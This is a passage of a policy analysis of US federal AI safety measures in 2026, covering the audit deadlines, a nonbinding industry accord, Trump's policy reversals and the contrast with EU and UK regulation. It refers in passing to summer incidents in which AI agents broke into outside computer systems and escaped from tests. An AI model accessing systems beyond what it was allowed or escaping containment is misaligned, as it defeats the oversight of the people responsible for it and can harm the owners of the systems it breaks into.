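| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
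| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase fairly describes what went wrong in July. None of the five commitments concerns jobs.

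Politics may have affected the timing, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and the companies and the White House both have an interest in showing that self-policing works before the new majority writes a law.

### Whether incidents or job losses mattered more

The incidents and the insiders' warnings explain the federal measures of 2026 better than job losses do. Mythos preceded the June order, and the break-ins and Coxon's resignation preceded the accord. The measures also fit those events in content, since they cover cybersecurity, audits and models that get into other people's computers. A response to layoffs would presumably have included help for laid-off workers.

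The layoff figures show no sign that a wave of job losses forced the change. Employers blamed AI for far more job cuts in May, when Trump cancelled his order, than in October, when he set up the task force. The counts are unreliable, though, and governments don't react to monthly figures that quickly.

Competition with China can't explain the swing either, because Trump cited the US lead over China as a reason for caution about regulation both before and after he agreed to safety measures, in May, September and November. That concern probably helped keep the measures weak.

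Job losses could still have mattered indirectly, by making people readier to believe the warnings. When Coxon resigned, the public already had a poor opinion of AI and the people selling it, and many workers expected to lose their jobs to it. Bernie Sanders, who had spent a year warning about lost jobs, promptly said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The 2025 Senate vote had also shown that unions, churches and some Republicans would resist the industry even before any major incident. And Trump himself treated the safety warnings and the opposition to data centers as a single political threat.

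But Coxon's warning that colleagues expected AI to threaten human life by the end of the decade would have attracted attention even in a country with full employment. The summer's break-ins had made the warning more believable, and Coxon's former colleagues confirmed it. The survey experiment by Battiston and colleagues is also evidence against the idea that job fears had made the public more receptive.

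The indirect effect is plausible but unproven. Data on who shared Coxon's posts could be used to test it. If people in occupations exposed to AI shared them much more often than people of similar age, education and politics in less exposed jobs, discontent over work probably gave the warning some of its reach. If the two groups shared them equally often, the break-ins and the drama of the resignation would be enough to explain how far the warning spread.

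### How erratic the policy was

Three signs of erratic policy are easy to check: the government reverses its position within months, the terms are voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty. Reversals matter most, because a government can keep to a light, voluntary approach for decades. But voluntary terms without penalties make the next reversal easy.

| Step | Reversed an earlier position? | Could companies refuse? | Penalty? |
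|---|---|---|---|
| Model review order, June 2 | Yes, Trump had refused to sign a similar order 12 days before | Yes | None |
| "Hoax" posts, September 14 | Yes, he had approved a guardrail in June | No terms to refuse | None |
| Accord, September 29 | Yes, he had rejected guardrails 15 days before | Yes | None |
| Audit deadlines, December 3 | No, they put dates on the accord | Yes | None |

Federal policy reversed three times in four months, which is erratic. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", so Trump or any of the companies could abandon it at any time.

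But the administration's policy changed far less than its language. From the first attempt at preemption to the December deadlines, the administration opposed binding rules for AI developers and wanted to stop states from making their own. Despite Trump's posts, companies faced few new federal duties that year.

The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the June order gave the director of the National Security Agency enough discretion to "weaponize" reviews against companies the government was fighting with. An administration that rejects general rules but sometimes acts against a single company is harder to predict than one with strict rules, and a developer can't prepare for such actions by making its models safer.

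The European Union responded to the same break-ins with a law it already had, so the European Commission didn't have to decide in September whether it believed in AI risk. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These may fail, because some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers the tests the agents escaped from.

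Britain is closer to the United States in relying on voluntary measures. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The United States is therefore not alone in lacking enforcement, but the sudden reversals seem to be unique to it, probably because so much American policy consisted of orders, posts and pledges that one person could change.

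A federal law would be harder to reverse. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests the midterms could bring a national standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto any such bill until January 2029, so its supporters may have to offer him the preemption he has wanted since 2025.
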